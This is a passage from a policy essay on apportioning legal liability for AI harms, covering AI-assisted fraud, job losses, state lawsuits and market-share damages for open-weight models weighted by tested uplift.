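### Fraud and job losses across a population

Suppose a state's yearly losses from fraud rise from $1 billion to $1.2 billion because criminals use AI. AI then accounts for a sixth of the losses, but most victims can't tell whether it helped to deceive them. If those victims sued individually, none could show that AI probably caused their loss, even though it caused $200 million of losses overall.

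The comparison with fossil fuels fits this case much better because many people suffer the harm, a few large companies supply most of the product, and the costs recur every year in amounts those companies can pay. A cost-recovery law like the one Frazier proposes would let the state collect the $200 million without identifying each victim.

The state would still have no unit like the tonne of carbon for dividing the bill among developers, because the amount of text a model produces doesn't show how much harm it has done. A single convincing letter may ruin a pensioner. The state could instead examine a sample of solved frauds and charge each developer according to its share of those that involved AI. Suppose criminals used AI in 250 of them, and one developer's model in 100 of those. That developer would pay 40% of the bill. If better safeguards cut its number to 50 while the others stayed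 the same, it would pay 50/200, or 25%, of a smaller bill. This would reward safety without requiring the state to trace every fraud, though criminals who are caught may not use the same models as those who escape.

The total losses from AI-assisted fraud would also be hard to estimate. Callahan and Mankin could remove Chevron's emissions from a climate model, but nobody has a comparable model of crime. Economists could compare losses in places that adopted AI earlier and later, but fraudsters often target people in other countries. Losses might also have risen because more people shop online. And if AI added $200 million in fraud losses but helped banks stop $150 million of other frauds, developers would argue that they owed only $50 million.

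Making developers pay for every loss could also make other people less careful. A company that usually phones a supplier before paying a changed invoice might stop if it knew an AI developer would cover any loss from fraud. The call might cost a few dollars and prevent a fraud that no developer could have detected.

Liability can also fail to give developers enough reason to fund precautions that help everyone. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, notes that liability alone is not an effective tool for providing public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay for them. Suppose a $50 million research project would halve the $200 million of AI fraud. A developer responsible for a quarter of the fraud would save only $25 million in damages, so it wouldn't fund the project alone, although the project would prevent $100 million of fraud every year.

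Job losses from AI, like climate damage from fossil fuels, can result from using the product as intended. But employers and developers generally commit no legal wrong by doing work more cheaply, whereas climate damage injures people's health and property. Fraud committed with AI is clearly wrong, but it comes from misuse, so it doesn't completely match climate damage either.

A tax would suit job losses better than liability would. The government could tax AI companies' revenue without working out which model had replaced which worker. The lack of a unit matters less here, because the main aim would be to raise money for people who lose their jobs, not to make each model safer.

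State governments are already suing over some widespread harms. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The harms they describe include suicide, dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking. Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of agents. As in the tobacco cases, the states can sue without being users themselves, and they can focus on what the company told the public. Congress could still block some claims of this kind by passing a law that preempts them.

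### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, has no logs of what people do with it and can't refuse their requests. Police might find a copy of the model on a terrorist's computer, along with his conversations. If he had deleted them, or the police never found him, the victims might not know that he had used AI.

This removes much of the traceability that Weil's argument depends on. But an attack with a downloaded model is still a particular event with identifiable victims, and most people who use the model do no harm. The DES cases are therefore a better comparison than fuel when investigators know that a terrorist used a downloaded model but do not know which model it was.

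Download figures would be a poor substitute for the market shares that courts used for DES, because people can copy a model without downloading it from the developer, and some models are more dangerous than others. A court could borrow Wisconsin's approach and consider how much risk each producer created. Suppose three models have 50%, 30% and 20% of the downloads, and tests show that the second gives a terrorist four times as much uplift as the first, while the third gives none.

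| Model | Share of downloads | Relative uplift | Downloads × uplift | Share of damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 1 | 50 | 29% |
| Second | 30% | 4 | 120 | 71% |
| Third | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The tests would have to include versions of the model without safeguards, because users can often remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Otherwise a model that seemed harmless in the tests might still be dangerous in a terrorist's hands.

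If an agent running on a downloaded model attacks someone, the victim's computer records might show how the attack happened but not who ran the agent, though a cloud company that hosted the agent might know. Axios asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model in the cloud and the agent harms another company. The business is the easiest to hold responsible, since it chose the model, the task and the safeguards. If nobody can find whoever ran the agent, the victim may be able to sue only the model's developer, and only if the attack reveals which model the agent used.

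Open-weight models also make the fraud case harder. Investigators who sampled solved frauds would have to rely on seized computers, with no developer's logs to check them against. They might then underestimate how often criminals used these models and charge too much to developers that keep good records.

Collecting damages could be another problem. An oil company earns something from every barrel it sells, but a developer that gives its model away may earn nothing from a copy that does great harm. The developer may also be in another country. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's damages awards, but he concedes that this may not be practical.

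Merck could withdraw Vioxx, and Anthropic can switch off a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall every copy of a model whose weights have been published. Bankrupting the developer wouldn't remove those copies from other people's computers. The threat of damages therefore has to deter the developer mainly before publication, while it can still decide to keep the weights private.
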